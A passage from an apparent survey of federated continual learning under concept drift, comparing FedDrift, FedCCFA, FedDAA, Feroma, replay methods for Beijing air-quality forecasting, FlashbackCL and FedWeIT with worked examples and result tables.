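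It does this with a distance between models. Let L_ij be the loss of model i on a sample of the data that belongs to model j. The distance is

D(i, j) = max(L_ij − L_ii, L_ji − L_jj, 0)

The first term is how much worse model i does on the other group's data than on its own, and the second is the same for model j. Suppose δ is 0.10 and two isolated firms have losses of 0.25 and 0.24 on their own mail. The first firm's model has a loss of 0.31 on the second firm's mail, and the second firm's model has a loss of 0.29 on the first's. The distance is max(0.06, 0.05, 0) = 0.06, which is below δ, so the server merges the models by averaging their weights in proportion to their data. If the old shared model has a loss of 0.20 on its own group's mail and 0.60 on the first firm's, the distance between the shared model and the first firm's model is at least 0.40, so the server keeps them separate.

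The server repeats the merging at every step, because two models of the same concept may start far apart and move closer as they train. After merging two models, it sets the new model's distance to any third model to the larger of the two old distances, which makes further mergers less likely.

FedDrift also keeps models that no client is currently using. If a firm goes back to its old rule, FedDrift can reuse the old model instead of learning the rule again.

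These steps add communication to training. With M models and P clients, the server sends M × P models at the start of each step, although during the training rounds each client handles only its own group's model. In one test with four concepts, FedDrift created seven models before merging them into four. Overall, it sent two to three times as many models as FedAvg. A variant that reduces communication by adding at most one global model per step never used more than four models, and its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower.

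The clients must also take part in every round and store their past data, which is feasible for hospitals but mostly not for phones. Clients can keep only the latest step's data, but this cut accuracy from 93.8% to 91.3% in the same four-concept test.

### Results on simulated drift

Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested FedDrift with ten clients over ten time steps, giving each client 500 new examples per step. After training at each step, they tested the models on the next step's data. The main results leave out the steps in which a client's concept changed, since the client had no chance to adapt.

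They used four kinds of data:

- **SINE** has points in a square, which a sine curve divides into two classes. The new concept swaps the two labels.
- **CIRCLE** asks whether a point lies inside a circle, and the new concept uses a different circle.
- **SEA** asks whether the sum of two numbers is below a threshold, and each concept has its own threshold. One label in ten is wrong.
- **MNIST** has handwritten digits, and each new concept swaps the labels of two digits.

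The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the number of concepts after each name. The last column is for a method that is given the true groups during training.

| Data | FedAvg | Best rival | FedDrift | True groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINE-2 | 52.1 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| CIRCLE-2 | 88.4 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| MNIST-2 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SEA-2 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
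| MNIST-4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| SEA-4 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Satellite images | 58.6 | 59.4 | 64.8 | – |

FedDrift's gain over FedAvg closely follows the limit on a single model's accuracy, which falls as the two rules label more inputs differently. In SINE-2 the rules differ on every input, and FedDrift gained 45 points. In the circle dataset they differ only inside the two circles, which do not overlap and together cover 27% of the square, and the gain was 9 points. Swapping two digits changes the labels of about a fifth of the images, and the gain was 8 points. In SEA-2 the thresholds for the sum of two numbers between 0 and 10 are 9 and 8, so the rules differ on only 8.5% of inputs, and the gain was less than 1 point. Training several models is worth the extra resources only when the rules often differ.

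FedAvg reached only 52.1% on SINE-2 partly because it kept training on all the stored data, so the old labels contradicted the new ones even after every client had switched. A single model that discarded data older than one step reached 86.3%.

FedDrift scored lower than its best rival on two datasets in the table, SINE-2 and SEA-2. In both cases the rival was IFCA, an earlier method that keeps a fixed number of models and assigns each client to the one with the lowest loss. Jothimurugesan and colleagues combined IFCA with discarding old data and gave it the true number of concepts, which FedDrift has to discover. IFCA relies on its randomly initialised models suiting different concepts by chance. This worked on SINE-2, where the change is extreme, but on CIRCLE-2 IFCA found the right groups in only one run out of five. On SEA-2 it never used more than one model, and its lead over FedDrift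 was within the variation between runs.

Sattler and colleagues' clustering method came close on SINE-2, with 96.9%, but it can only split groups. When a second wave of clients adopted the new concept, the method could not add them to the existing group, so it trained several models for the same concept, each on less data.

Leaving out the time steps when drift occurs raises the measured accuracy of every method that adapts. With those steps included, FedDrift scored 87.8% on SINE-2 and FedAvg 47.4%. Even the method that knew the true groups fell to 88.8%, because a client keeps using its old model until data from the new concept arrives. On MNIST-4, FedDrift's lead over FedAvg shrank from about 11 points to about 4. These lower figures are more useful to an organisation that wants to predict how well its model will do next month, since it cannot leave out the months in which something changes.

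Jothimurugesan and colleagues also chose the δ that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. This makes the results slightly optimistic, but using a fixed δ of 0.04 changed them by at most 1 point.

### When a shared model does better

An extra test shows where the approach breaks down. The clients again received handwritten digits, with four concepts in the same staggered pattern, but this time each concept consisted of different digits: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 6 and 7. The labels were all correct, so a single model could have learned all eight digits.

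Without the drift steps, FedDrift scored 99.6% and FedAvg 90.1%. With them, FedDrift fell to 70.7% and FedAvg to 81.6%. Adaptive-FedAvg, a single model with an adjustable learning rate, did best with 89.4%.

When a client moves from the digits 0 and 1 to 2 and 3, its specialised model has not been trained on the new digits and gets almost everything wrong at first. A shared model has already learned them from clients that met them earlier. Even the method given the true groups scored only 70.8%, so better grouping would not have helped.

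Staggered drift can therefore be an advantage. If one hospital sees a new disease a month before the others, a shared model can learn to recognise it before patients with the disease arrive elsewhere. Separate models lose this advantage. They are worth using when clients need different answers to the same input, but not when clients only see different inputs.

### Satellite images from five regions

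The only test with naturally occurring drift used *Functional Map of the World*, a collection of satellite images labelled by type of building or land use. Jothimurugesan and colleagues took the ten most common types and treated Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania as five clients. The images from 2002 to 2009 formed the first time step, and each year from 2010 to 2017 formed another.

The mix of buildings in the African images changed much faster than in the world as a whole. Places of worship became less common and single-unit homes more common. The change is small in the world average because the other four regions dilute it. After a large change in 2014, a single model trained on all the regions classified 48% of African images correctly, compared with 66% elsewhere. A drift detector that monitors only the worldwide figures is unlikely to detect the change.

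In 2014, FedDrift moved Africa from its previous group to Oceania's existing model, because that model fitted the new African images better than the others did. Africa shared that model for two years and then got its own for 2016 and 2017. FedDrift also gave Europe and the Americas new models in 2015. FedDrift's average accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 58.6% for FedAvg and 59.4% for the best of the other methods. These averages include every step, since nobody knows exactly when a gradual change occurs.

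This is label drift, so the models did not have to learn directly contradictory rules. The mix of buildings in a region still affects the best guess for an ambiguous image, just as the share of spam affects the best guess for an ambiguous message. The result suggests that separate models can also help with this milder kind of real change, though it comes from five clients and one dataset.

### Skewed clients, shared models and missing labels

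FedDrift treats a large difference in loss as evidence of a different concept, but skew in the clients' data can also produce one. Suppose two firms use the same spam rule, but spam makes up 90% of the mail at one and 10% at the other. A model trained at the first firm tends to answer "spam" and does badly at the second. The distance between their models may then exceed δ, and the server will keep the firms on separate models although they should share one.

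Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested FedDrift on clothing images in *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*. With the images spread evenly across clients, FedDrift created new models when the labels changed and then merged them correctly. When each client had an unusual mix of clothing, it created the models but failed to merge those for the same concept, so each one trained on too little data.

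Chen and colleagues then measured the effect on accuracy using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 clients that had uneven mixes of classes. Halfway through training, groups of clients swapped the labels of different pairs of classes. FedDrift finished with 48.2% accuracy, below FedAvg's 61.0%. Without drift, both scored 78.6%. On the clothing images with drift, FedDrift scored 79.0% and FedAvg 67.8%. They tuned FedDrift's threshold on data without drift, so a value chosen for drifting data might have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10.

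FedCCFA shares most of the network among all clients and groups clients only for the last layer. When a client swaps the labels of cats and dogs, the pictures don't change, so the layers that extract features from them can stay as they are. Each client first trains its last layer with the rest of the network fixed, then trains the rest.

To find clients with the same labelling rule, FedCCFA has every client train a temporary last layer from the same starting weights, on five examples of each class. With the same start and balanced data, differences in these weights mostly reflect differences in the rule. The server compares the weights class by class, so two clients that label cats and dogs differently can still share what they have learned about lorries, whereas FedDrift would give them entirely separate models.

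FedCCFA reached 77.0% on CIFAR-10, 1.4 points below its score without drift. The balanced sample mattered. In a test with 100 clients, grouping by the ordinary last layers gave 68.4%, compared with 73.2% for the temporary ones and 73.6% with perfect knowledge of the groups. The method depends on good features. On CINIC-10, a larger and harder dataset, with very uneven clients, it scored 40.9% and FedAvg scored 42.2%. It also needs a few labelled examples of every class at every client, which a firm that never sees one of the classes cannot provide.

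FedDrift also raises a privacy concern. When it isolates a client, the server sends that client's model to all the others to test. Secure aggregation cannot hide the model, because a group of one has no other updates to add it to. A single client's model can reveal what its user typed, as Suliman and Leith showed by recovering words from next-word models. Jothimurugesan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest combining FedDrift with noise or other protections in future work.

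FedDrift also needs labels, because a client can only compute a loss if it knows the right answers. Typing supplies them automatically, but for satellite images someone has to identify the buildings first, and until then the client keeps using its old model. The test needs enough examples as well, because a single batch of faulty data can raise the loss as much as real drift does and lead FedDrift to create an unnecessary model.

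### Separating a changed rule from changed inputs

Turning a photograph on its side raises a model's loss without changing what the photograph shows. FedDrift may respond by starting a new model, which then trains without the upright photographs because they belong to the old group. *FedDAA* tries to avoid this by checking whether the rule linking inputs to labels has changed before deciding which data to use.

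For each class, a client averages the model's outputs on its examples of that class. It sends the table of averages, called a prototype, to the server. The server sorts the prototypes into groups and chooses the number of groups that separates them most cleanly. If a client's prototypes for the previous and current steps fall into different groups, the method treats the rule as changed, and the client trains only on its new data. Otherwise, the client trains on the data from both steps.

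Over the test's six time steps, the number of labelling rules grew from two to four, the images were rotated by 120 degrees at each step, and the mix of classes changed. On CIFAR-10, *FedDAA* averaged 66.0%, FedDrift 58.2% and FedAvg 35.2%. A method given the true groups reached 66.6%.

After the last step, both methods had adapted about equally well to images at the current angle, where FedDrift scored between 69% and 71% and *FedDAA* between 71% and 72%, depending on the rule. On images at the two earlier angles, FedDrift fell to between 28% and 48%, while *FedDAA* stayed between 60% and 71%. *FedDAA*'s gain over FedDrift therefore came almost entirely from forgetting less of what it had learned from the earlier images.

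Like FedDrift, *FedDAA* needs labels, because a client must know an example's class to build a prototype. The prototypes also average the model's outputs on the client's own inputs, so a large enough change in those inputs will shift them even if the rule stays the same.

*RC-FCL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a client's new data with synthetic examples of old concepts, which a generative model produces class by class. The client then gives more weight to informative examples, and the server accounts for the size of each client's drift when combining updates. The abstract describes the results as competitive with the best existing methods.

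### Matching clients by their data or location

Feroma, a method by Li and colleagues, matches clients by statistical profiles of their data and does not need to test every model on every client. Li and colleagues could not run FedDrift with 50 or 100 clients because it needed too much computation, whereas Feroma took about as long as FedAvg.

They averaged results over four kinds of difference between clients, three levels of severity and three speeds of drift. On CIFAR-10, Feroma scored 44.2%, FedAvg 33.0% and FedDrift 29.2%. FedDrift scored below FedAvg on four of the six datasets. On the other two it nearly matched Feroma, scoring 72.3% against 72.4% on chest X-rays and 42.1% against 42.4% on photographs of household objects.

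The speed of drift probably explains part of this. Clients' data changed every one, two or four rounds, whereas in Jothimurugesan and colleagues' simulations it stayed the same for 100 rounds at a time, long enough for a new model to train and for the server to merge it with others. A method built for monthly changes will look poor when the data changes every round, but few organisations would face drift that fast.

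The three comparisons on CIFAR-10 show how much the ranking depends on the test:

| Comparison | FedAvg | FedDrift | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (FedCCFA) | 61.0 | 48.2 | 77.0 |
| *FedDAA* | 35.2 | 58.2 | 66.0 |
| Li and colleagues (Feroma) | 33.0 | 29.2 | 44.2 |

FedDrift beat FedAvg by 23 points in the *FedDAA* test, where a change of rule alters the label of every image. It lost to FedAvg by 13 points in Chen and colleagues' test, where each change affects only two classes and the clients' data is heavily skewed. Each paper's own method came first in its test, so these results don't show which of the three methods is best.

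The objection about single clients' models still applies to Feroma, despite its noise-protected profiles. If only one earlier profile is similar enough, the client receives the model of that one client. After training, a new client also receives a single client's model, from whichever client had the closest profile in the final round. Feroma can also lose a concept that no client holds in that round, because it keeps no older models. Profiles without labels cannot be used to detect a changed rule, so Li and colleagues recommend giving new clients a small labelled sample to help choose the right model.

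For devices that move, location can take the place of a profile. *C2FL* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2026) considers vehicles, drones and phones that sense their surroundings, and assumes that neighbouring devices see similar things. Without a central server, the devices exchange messages with their neighbours and elect a leader within a set distance. The leader averages its group's models and sends back the result. When a device moves to another area, its data changes at a different time from everyone else's, and it joins the group there.

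Such a device retains what it learned before by replaying examples stored from earlier areas and by adopting the local group's model only gradually. With Domini and colleagues' settings, it mixes in 1/30 of the group's model after one round in an area, 1/10 after three rounds and 3/10 from the ninth round onwards.

The C2FL experiments simulated 50 devices in four areas, each with its own selection of handwritten characters. A fifth of the devices moved to the next area every 30 rounds. With ordinary group training, a device's accuracy on an area's characters dropped sharply after it left. With C2FL, it kept most of that accuracy. C2FL also had the highest total accuracy across the four areas. Replaying stored examples without cooperation came second, well ahead of cooperation without replay, so most of the gain came from replay. Cooperation helped mainly in the first 30 rounds, before devices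 began moving.

The devices could store an unlimited number of examples, which real phones and drones cannot. Domini and colleagues also did not compare C2FL with FedDrift. Grouping by location does not require labels or exchanging every model, but it works only if nearby devices have similar data. Two neighbouring devices whose users want opposite answers would still average their models.

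## Federated forecasting: keeping one model current on an unbroken stream

FedDrift's simulations divided time into steps, so every client knew when new data had begun. An hourly stream of sensor readings has no such markers, so the system has to detect when its model is out of date. Researchers call training on such a stream, with no announced boundaries between tasks, *task-free* continual learning. Hallak and Kem (2026) studied it for air-quality forecasts, with one shared model for all clients, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*.

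The clients are twelve monitoring stations in Beijing, which recorded pollutants and weather every hour from March 2013 to February 2017. The stations first use FedAvg to train a shared model on one year of data, the *base period*. The other three years then arrive in order. The model uses the last 12 hours of measurements to forecast temperature, fine particles (PM2.5) or wind speed 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead, which makes nine separate tests.

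The model forecasts each value before it arrives and can train on it only afterwards. Its error on the stream therefore measures performance on later data, which final average accuracy does not. The true value arrives a few hours after the forecast and serves as its label, just as the next word a user types does in keyboard prediction.

### Updating when the error stays high

Each station measures its forecasts by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and measurement. An update then works as follows:

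1. Before the stream starts, each station computes the error in many short windows of the base period. It finds the median and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the typical distance of a window's error from that median.
2. It sets a threshold of median + 1.4826 × MAD.
3. During the stream, it compares the error in each new window with the threshold.
4. If the error stays above the threshold for two windows, the station reports drift.
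5. All twelve stations train for five rounds on recent and stored data, and the server averages their models.

Suppose a station's median error is 0.10 and its MAD is 0.02. The threshold is 0.10 + 1.4826 × 0.02 = 0.13, so errors of 0.14 and 0.15 in successive windows trigger an update, but 0.15 followed by 0.11 does not. A few days of extreme smog in the base year barely change the median but could raise an average enough to hide later drift.

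The threshold is fairly low. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD equal to one standard deviation if the errors are normally distributed, and then 16% of windows would exceed the threshold without any drift. Two in a row would exceed it 2.5% of the time if windows were independent. With twelve independent stations, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 26% of checks. Real errors are correlated across hours and stations, so the true rate will differ. Hallak and Kem did not compare the trigger with updates on a fixed schedule, so their results don't show how much communication it saves.

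Stations whose error has not risen also train because FedAvg averages only the models it receives. If the drifted station trained alone, its model would become the shared model, fitted to one part of the city. Data from the other stations keeps the shared model suitable for them, and they get a head start if the same conditions reach them later. The drawback is a weaker correction, because with equal amounts of data, a change that only one station needs gets a twelfth of the weight in the average.

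*RC-FCL* starts from the problem that clients drifting at different times send conflicting updates, and that treating all updates alike makes training unstable. If two stations needed opposite forecasts from the same measurements, they would need separate models, as in FedDrift.

### A permanent store and a rolling one

During an update, each station mixes its recent data with samples from two stores. The permanent store holds a representative 10% of the base period, roughly 880 hourly samples, and never changes. The rolling store holds the latest 300 samples from the stream, about twelve days of data, and each new sample replaces the oldest. The station draws each stored sample from the permanent store with probability 0.8 and from the rolling store with probability 0.2.

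Ordinary replay keeps a single buffer, where samples from the stream gradually replace those from the base period. Hallak and Kem compared both forms of replay with five other approaches. One model never updated, and another kept training on recent data. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence penalise changes to weights that mattered earlier. *Learning without forgetting* uses distillation, training the model to reproduce an older copy's outputs on the new data.

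The score they report is the error on the stream plus forgetting, which is the rise in error on the base period between the original model and the final one. Lower is better. The table gives averages over the three forecast lengths:

| Method | Temperature | Fine particles | Wind speed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.245 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.188 |
| Continued training | 0.229 | 0.165 | 0.172 | 0.189 |
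| Learning without forgetting | 0.229 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.188 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.229 | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.183 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.225 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.180 |
| Ordinary replay | 0.208 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.176 |
| Two-tier replay | 0.192 | 0.132 | 0.144 | 0.156 |

Two-tier replay had the lowest score in all nine tests, and its average was 11.4% below that of ordinary replay. The largest improvement was in six-hour forecasts of fine particles, where the score fell from 0.150 to 0.108. On wind speed, the model that never updated beat every method except two-tier replay, so unnecessary updates can make forecasts worse.

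This score combines accuracy after drift with retention. Hallak and Kem recorded the two parts separately and put detailed result files online with their code, but their paper reports only the sum. The model that never updated cannot forget, so its 0.188 is entirely error on the stream. For the other methods, a score of 0.156 could mean, for example, a stream error of 0.156 with no forgetting, or a stream error of 0.176 and a final model that does 0.020 better on the base period.

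The retention test also favours the permanent store, because it covers only the base period, which is the period that store preserves. By January 2017, the permanent store holds samples from the winter of 2013–14 and the rolling store holds the past few days. Neither contains anything from the two winters in between, and the retention score does not measure whether the model has forgotten them.

### Accuracy and forgetting measured separately

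*Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (Hallak and Kem, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with the same stations and gives the two figures separately. The stations trained for 30 rounds on each of eleven seasons, and the start of each season was known. Forgetting is the average rise in error on earlier seasons after training on the last one. The other columns give the error on each season just after training on it. All errors are multiplied by 1,000.

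| Target | Forgetting, continued training | New-season error, continued training | Forgetting, replay | New-season error, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.32 | 43.28 | −0.63 | 42.60 |
| Fine particles | 5.25 | 80.52 | −0.03 | 79.19 |
| Wind speed | 8.44 | 136.69 | −0.16 | 135.61 |

Replay was better on both counts, and its negative forgetting means forecasts for earlier seasons improved slightly. Even without protection, forgetting was only 3% to 7% of the error, probably because the stations forecast the same quantity all year and every season came back.

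Hallak and Kem tuned each protective method until its forgetting fell below 0.1, so their near-zero forgetting partly reflects the tuning. The methods differ in how well they still learned. With elastic weight consolidation, the new-season error for temperature was 50.46, 17% higher than with no protection.

The best share of each season's data to store was 15% for temperature, 20% for fine particles and 25% for wind speed. Storing more made the model worse at learning new seasons.

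### Seasonal clothing

Forgetting is far worse when whole classes disappear from the data. Kokkula, David and Baruah (2026), in *Federated Learning Under Temporal Drift*, simulated this with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of ten types of clothing. Ten clients trained for five rounds on all ten types, then for five rounds on each of four seasons. For example, winter had only coats, ankle boots and pullovers, and summer had only T-shirts, dresses and sandals.

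FedAvg reached 74% accuracy in the first phase, then fell to between 26% and 36% and finished at 28%. When the data did not vary by season, it finished at 78%. Kokkula and colleagues tested on all ten clothing types throughout, and in summer the model misclassified every out-of-season type. A model that recognised only the three summer types could score at most 30%. The fall is therefore a fair measure of forgetting, but it exaggerates the harm to a shop that sells only summer clothes in summer.

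They then gave each client a store of past images, which it added to its training data in every round:

| Images stored per type | Final accuracy | Memory per client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 KB |
| 10 | 65% | 78 KB |
| 25 | 74% | 196 KB |
| 50 | 78% | 392 KB |
| 100 | 80% | 784 KB |

FedAvg scored 50 points lower with seasons than without them. Ten images of each type recovered 37 of those points, and 50 of each type recovered all of them.

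Each client filled its store and then stopped adding to it. The first phase gave a client about 100 images of each type, so a store of 50 per type should have been full before the first season began. In effect it was a permanent store from a base period, like the one at the Beijing stations. A store of 100 per type held almost all of a client's 1,000 initial images. A fixed store works here because a sandal looks the same and has the same label every year. If sandals changed shape, the store would never include the new ones.

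A client can also use stored samples to check an update instead of training on them, as in Fed-A-GEM (Dai et al., *Buffer-Based Gradient Projection for Continual Federated Learning*). The server combines the clients' gradients on their stored samples into a reference direction. If a step on new data would raise the loss on the stored samples, the client removes the part of the step that points against the reference. For example, with a reference of (0, 1), a step of (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). Adding Fed-A-GEM to existing methods raised accuracy by up to 27% in a task-incremental test on CIFAR-100.

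### Why running label counts mislead after a shift

Some systems use a statistic in place of stored data to estimate what the model knows. *Flashback* (2024) introduced a method that uses the number of training examples of each class, after experiments suggested that a model's accuracy on a class follows this count. A client trains on its own labels and also imitates the global model, with a weight that depends on the two counts:

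weight on the global model for class c = π_c / (ν_c + π_c)

π_c is the running total of class c examples across the federation, and ν_c is the client's own count. If the federation's total for ships is 10,000 photographs and the client has 200, the weight is 98%.

*FlashbackCL* (Ojewale, Chis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the total π_c can only rise. If ships become rare, it stays at 10,000, even though that number reflects data the federation saw long ago. Much of each client's training still goes to imitating the model's old answers about ships, so the client adapts more slowly to the classes it holds now. The total also doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten since then. When the mix of classes doesn't change, the total is useful because it smooths out random variation in which clients take part in each round.

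FlashbackCL multiplies the total by 0.97 at the start of each round, before adding new examples. If no more ships arrive, a total of 10,000 falls to about 3,000 after 40 rounds and 870 after 80. By then, the weight at the client with 200 ships has fallen to 81%.

It also adds a class-balanced store. When the store is full, a new example of any class other than the largest replaces a random example of the largest class. For example, if the store holds 50 cats and 50 dogs when lorries begin to arrive, lorries replace cats and dogs until each class has about a third of the places. After that, new lorries can only replace other lorries. A rolling store of 100 would lose every cat and dog after 100 lorries. Ojewale and colleagues first tried giving priority to classes with low totals, but new classes start near zero and quickly replaced everything else in the store.

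In a CIFAR-10 test with 50 clients, only two of the ten classes were present at a time. After abrupt changes, FedAvg finished with 15.7% accuracy, Flashback with 51.9% and FlashbackCL with 56.6%. Average forgetting was 0.126 with Flashback and 0.073 with FlashbackCL when the changes were abrupt, and 0.112 and 0.036 when they were gradual.

Most of Flashback's lead over FedAvg came from 1,250 images on the server, a random sample of the training data covering all ten classes. Without them, Flashback scored 15.9% and FlashbackCL 39.0%. The server's sample acted much like a permanent store, and few real systems would have a sample that matched the clients' data so closely.

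The results support the store more strongly than the diagnosis about label counts. In a test on CIFAR-100, the versions without the store, including the one that only let the totals decay, did worse than the original Flashback. The stores were also large, since the method's formula lets a client that joins one round in five keep 1,000 images, and the average client had only 975 in total. When the data did not change, FedAvg beat both methods on CIFAR-100, with 30.8% against 26.5% for FlashbackCL and 23.0% for Flashback.

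Other researchers study how to choose and use the stored samples. In *Federated Continual Learning Goes Online*, Serra and Buettner (2025) use the model's uncertainty to manage the memory. In *From Selection to Scheduling*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that most work focuses on which samples to keep and neglects how to train on them.

### How much weight old data should get

Every such system must choose how much to rely on old samples, and the 0.8 probability at the Beijing stations is one answer. Old samples add information and stabilize training, but they may no longer reflect current conditions.

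Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Data Streams*, isolate the benefits of old data by assuming that no client's distribution changes. Some clients hold a fixed historical dataset and train on it in every round. Others, such as small sensors, can keep only their newest samples and use each one once. The problem is how much weight the server should give each group.

Equal weight for every sample makes the best use of the information. Marfoq and colleagues measure this by an effective number of samples,

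N_eff = 1 / Σ p_i²

where p_i is the share of the total weight that sample i receives during training. With 20 old and 80 new samples weighted equally, N_eff is 100. If the old ones receive half the total weight, it drops to 64, and if they receive all of it, to 20.

But the new samples differ from round to round, so the objective keeps changing and the model has difficulty settling, whereas the old samples give the same objective every round. Ignoring new data therefore makes training faster than weighting all samples equally, but leads to a slightly worse model. Marfoq and colleagues derive an error bound that combines both effects, estimate its constants from a little historical data, and choose the weights that minimise it.

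When historical data made up 20% of the total, the weighting rule gave it 45% of the weight on CIFAR-10 and reached 66.9% accuracy. Equal weighting reached 61.5%, training on historical data alone 59.8%, and training on new data alone 59.6%. On handwritten characters, the rule gave historical data all the weight and reached 66.1%, compared with 55.4% for equal weighting. Training on new data alone was never best, even when historical data made up only 5% of the total.

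Those results depend on the old samples still being correct. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (Peng, Zhang and Tang, 2025) considers the case where they no longer are. It models drift as a Markov chain, in which the data's distribution jumps between a fixed set of states and the chance of each jump depends only on the current state. For example, rotated photographs could have four states, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

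After each update, the new model first serves the distribution it trained on. The distribution then changes, and the model has to serve unfamiliar data until its replacement is ready. If these stages take up shares τ₁ and τ₂ of the time, the error for one period is

G = τ₁ (L_current − L_train) + τ₂ (L_next − L_train)

where the L terms are the average losses on the current data, the next data and the training data. Suppose these are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.20, and retraining takes a quarter of the period. Then G = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20. If retraining takes only an eighth of the period, G falls to 0.15.

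The *Stationary Generalization Error* is the average of G over every possible sequence of previous, current and next states, weighted by how often the chain produces each sequence in the long run:

Ḡ = Σ p(previous) p(current | previous) p(next | current) G(current, next)

Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on this quantity. One part of the bound depends on how closely the model fits individual training samples, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. The other part depends on the *KL divergence* between states, a measure of how different two distributions are, and remains even with unlimited data. The bound falls when the system has more clients, retrains faster or gives more weight to new data.

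This advice differs from that of Marfoq and colleagues because it rests on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues derive it for very large samples, where old data adds no information and can only be out of date. Marfoq and colleagues assume limited samples and no drift, so old data cannot be out of date. A Beijing station has only a few days of new data when it updates, and many of the patterns in its data from previous years still hold, which helps explain why a weight as high as 0.8 on the permanent store worked. The same weight would harm a spam filter after a firm had reclassified its newsletters, because most of the stored samples it drew would predate the change.

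Peng and colleagues' algorithm trains on new data but penalises differences between the network's internal features for old and new data. When they rotated the images to a different angle every 100 rounds, it averaged 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training, and 61.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 53.0%. Two methods that adjust the learning rate after drift did worse than ordinary training. The measure does not include data from earlier states, so a model can score well on it and still forget a state that will return.

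### The price of faster updates and stored data

Faster retraining costs money. In Peng and colleagues' model, a round lasts as long as the slowest client needs to compute and send its update. With their settings, a client processes 600 samples five times per round, which takes 30 seconds on a 1 GHz processor and 15 seconds at 2 GHz. Doubling the speed doubles the hardware cost and quadruples the operating cost of the computation. Going from 2 GHz to 4 GHz would quadruple the operating cost again but save only another 7.5 seconds.

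The error bound falls linearly with retraining time, so early improvements are cheap and later ones increasingly expensive. For a given budget, it is best for all clients to finish each round at the same time, since a faster client would only wait for the others. These curves come from the theoretical bound and a cost formula, not from measured bills.

Replaying stored data adds computation as well as memory. At the Beijing stations, replay with announced seasons used 52% to 67% more processor time than continued training. FlashbackCL's replay adds about 50% to each training step. Storing 50 grey images of each clothing type takes only 392 KB, but memory use grows with sample size and the number of classes.

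Replay fits the usual definition of federated learning because raw data stays on the client, but how long the client keeps that data can be a problem. Phones delete Gboard's training examples after a limited time, and storing someone's messages permanently would defeat the purpose of that limit. The client would also have to remove any stored message that the user later deleted. Air-quality measurements from Beijing don't raise these problems. Clients can avoid storing real samples by generating artificial ones, but the generator has to learn what the old data looked like.

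The updates can also reveal the stations' data, and Kokkula and colleagues used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy to prevent this. Secure aggregation would hide each station's update from the server, but the server would still learn from an alarm which station's data has changed.

Differential privacy would limit how often the system can respond to drift, just as it limits how often Google can retrain Gboard. Every alarm at the Beijing stations makes all twelve train for five rounds, so with fresh noise in each round, twenty alarms in a year would cause twenty times the privacy loss of one.

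## FedWeIT: clients that each learn their own sequence of tasks

The Beijing stations all forecast the same quantities, so one shared model suited them. In other settings, each client learns its own sequence of tasks. One hospital may train a model to recognise pneumonia on CT scans, then kidney stones, then COVID-19, while another trains on different diseases in a different order. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2021) posed this problem in *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer* and proposed a method for it, FedWeIT.

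In the FedWeIT setting, each client has a private sequence of tasks and can use a task's data only while training on that task. Clients may be working on unrelated tasks at the same time. The goal is a good model for each client instead of one global model, and the server passes on what one client has learned in case it helps another.

Whether another client's weights help depends on the tasks. In a small experiment, a client learned to read handwritten digits while receiving weights from another client. Weights trained on photographs of house numbers helped it learn faster and both start and finish with higher accuracy, while weights trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 made it do worse than it did alone. Yoon and colleagues call this harm *inter-client interference*.

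### How averaging weakens elastic weight consolidation

A client could try to solve its own forgetting problem first and then join ordinary federated training. The best-known protection is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After a model has learned task A, EWC trains it on task B with this loss:

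L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)², summed over the weights i

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. F_i is the weight's *Fisher information*, which measures how much the model's predictions on task A change when that weight changes slightly.

Suppose λ is 10 and task B would move two weights by 0.1 each, one with F = 4 and the other with F = 0.01. Moving the first adds 5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the loss. Moving the second adds only 0.0005, so training can change it almost freely. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the 2016 paper, found that EWC forgot much less than ordinary training but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

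Yoon and colleagues tested EWC with and without federated learning. They built 50 tasks from eight image collections, including digits, clothing, faces and traffic signs. Nearly every task has five classes, and no class appears in two tasks. Five clients learned ten tasks each. The final average accuracy was 74.2% when each client trained alone with EWC, but 68.3% when the server also averaged their weights using FedProx. FedProx is a version of FedAvg that discourages clients' weights from moving far from the global model's.

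EWC's penalty applies only while a client is training. Suppose a weight that matters for one client's old tasks is 0.50 on that client, and the other four clients have moved it to 0.10. The server averages the five values to get (0.50 + 4 × 0.10) / 5 = 0.18. The penalty can pull the weight back during the client's next round of training, but then the server averages it again.

Accuracy fell by 6 points, but forgetting rose only from about 10 points to 12, so the clients must also have learned their new tasks less well.

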